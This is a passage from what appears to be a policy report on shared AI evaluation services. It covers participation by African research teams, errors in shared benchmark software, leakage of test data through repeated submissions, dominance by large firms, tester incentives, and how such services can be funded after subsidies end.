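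Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa. In one, hospitals in five countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that was led from Barcelona and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. The African hospitals lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the study themselves, so more computing would not necessarily have helped. By contrast, a South African team kept control of the design, work and publication when it tested how well models recognise sentiment in local languages. It used its university's hardware and a modest amount of rented computing.

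Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in future exercises should lead at least one topic, including its scoring, and have its own access to the models and computing. They also propose written terms that last for several years. The organisers should check model judges separately in each language. Participants should be free to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped to build.

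These conditions would raise costs, because each of ten institutes would need its own team trained to run a model. It would be cheaper for the lead to run the main test and for each participant to rerun a small part of it. The same rules would suit a group of municipalities. One could write the questions on housing and another the questions on school meals, and any municipality that leaves the group should be able to keep the full set.

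### Errors, false comfort and leaks

A single platform can give every user the same wrong answer. If Singapore had run the first exercise alone, its score of 89.9 might have gone unchallenged. In a smaller example from the hacking tests, the instructions for one task gave a filename as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Anyone who reuses that copy of the benchmark will have the same error in their tests.

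The best protection against errors in shared test software is for a second team to rerun a sample of the questions with different software. If an error affects 6.3 per cent of answers, as Singapore's apparently did, a rerun of 50 random questions has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Someone then has to read the answers that differ between the two runs, because models also vary by chance. The platform should keep a record of who used which version, so that it can warn them and rescore their saved answers. A little duplication is worth keeping to catch such errors, although the EU's coordination project for its test facilities aims to save money by avoiding duplicated effort, according to Adra's *CoordinaTEF*.

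Good results on shared tests may also lead people to trust applications that the tests did not cover. Tests are easiest to share when they cover general models, and AI Verify Foundation found that much current testing concentrates on these and neglects finished applications. NIST warns against expecting results on AITE's few tasks to carry over to new data. A city could not tell from a high score on AITE's public safety images whether an alarm system works with its own cameras at night.

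A shared service can reduce this risk by selling the two kinds of test together. A buyer would use the common scores to draw up a shortlist, then receive a fixed number of days of expert time for testing its own application.

Secret test data can leak through scores even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, to a test with 641 pass-or-fail items. If chance affects each version separately, the best will score about 83.5 per cent, and the developer can advertise that score. With 10,000 items, the best would score only about 81 per cent. The developer can also use the scores to learn which changes suit the test, and its advantage then grows with each submission.

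A shared test service should limit how often each organisation can submit, perhaps to twice a year, and keep back a second set of questions to confirm surprising results. Replacing some questions each year also helps. A data provider that also builds models should not compete on tests that use its own data, since it has seen the answers. When a closed model is tested through its developer's own service, the contract has to prohibit the developer from keeping the questions.

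### Capture and closure

Large firms can crowd out the organisations that a shared service is meant to help. NIST tests models in the order it receives them. Under that rule, if one company submits 60 models to a service that can test ten a week, the next developer waits six weeks. NIST's choice of datasets carries a similar risk, because in the early phases it will select them by how easy they are to add and how much impact they are likely to have. A large company with clean data and a legal department will probably look easier to work with than a rural health authority.

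Limiting submissions solves most of the queueing problem, and the service can reserve some places for small firms and public bodies. The EU admits large firms at full price and gives small firms a discount, which is sensible provided the large firms' bookings do not fill the sites. Users should also have seats on the body that sets priorities, but no company should vote on a test that its own model will take.

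In a brokered scheme, testers who hope for repeat business have the same reason to be lenient that paid auditors do. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms but does not remove this incentive. The broker could keep a confidential copy of each report and have another accredited firm recheck a few every year. Singapore's current rules would not allow this without the participants' consent, so consent would have to become a condition of any subsidy.

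Funding may also run out. All 12 of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied depended on time-limited resources, and one had pieced together computing credits from five sources. Such funding can pay for a good study, but not for retesting each new model. The EU's planned generative AI facility has the same weakness on a larger scale. If it spends €10 million over three years and the subsidy then ends, 200 firms would each have to pay about €17,000 a year to maintain the same level of service. Many small firms would leave, and the price for the rest would rise because fewer firms would share the fixed cost.

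A funder should ask for a plan for the fourth year before it pays for the first. Fees could start low and rise in announced steps, with public money reserved for first-time users. A ministry that will need the service anyway could commit to buying a set number of tests each year to cover part of the fixed costs. The grant should also require the operator to use open formats and to hand the software, saved results and secret questions to a named public body if the service closes. Users could then repeat their old tests elsewhere without the secret questions becoming public.
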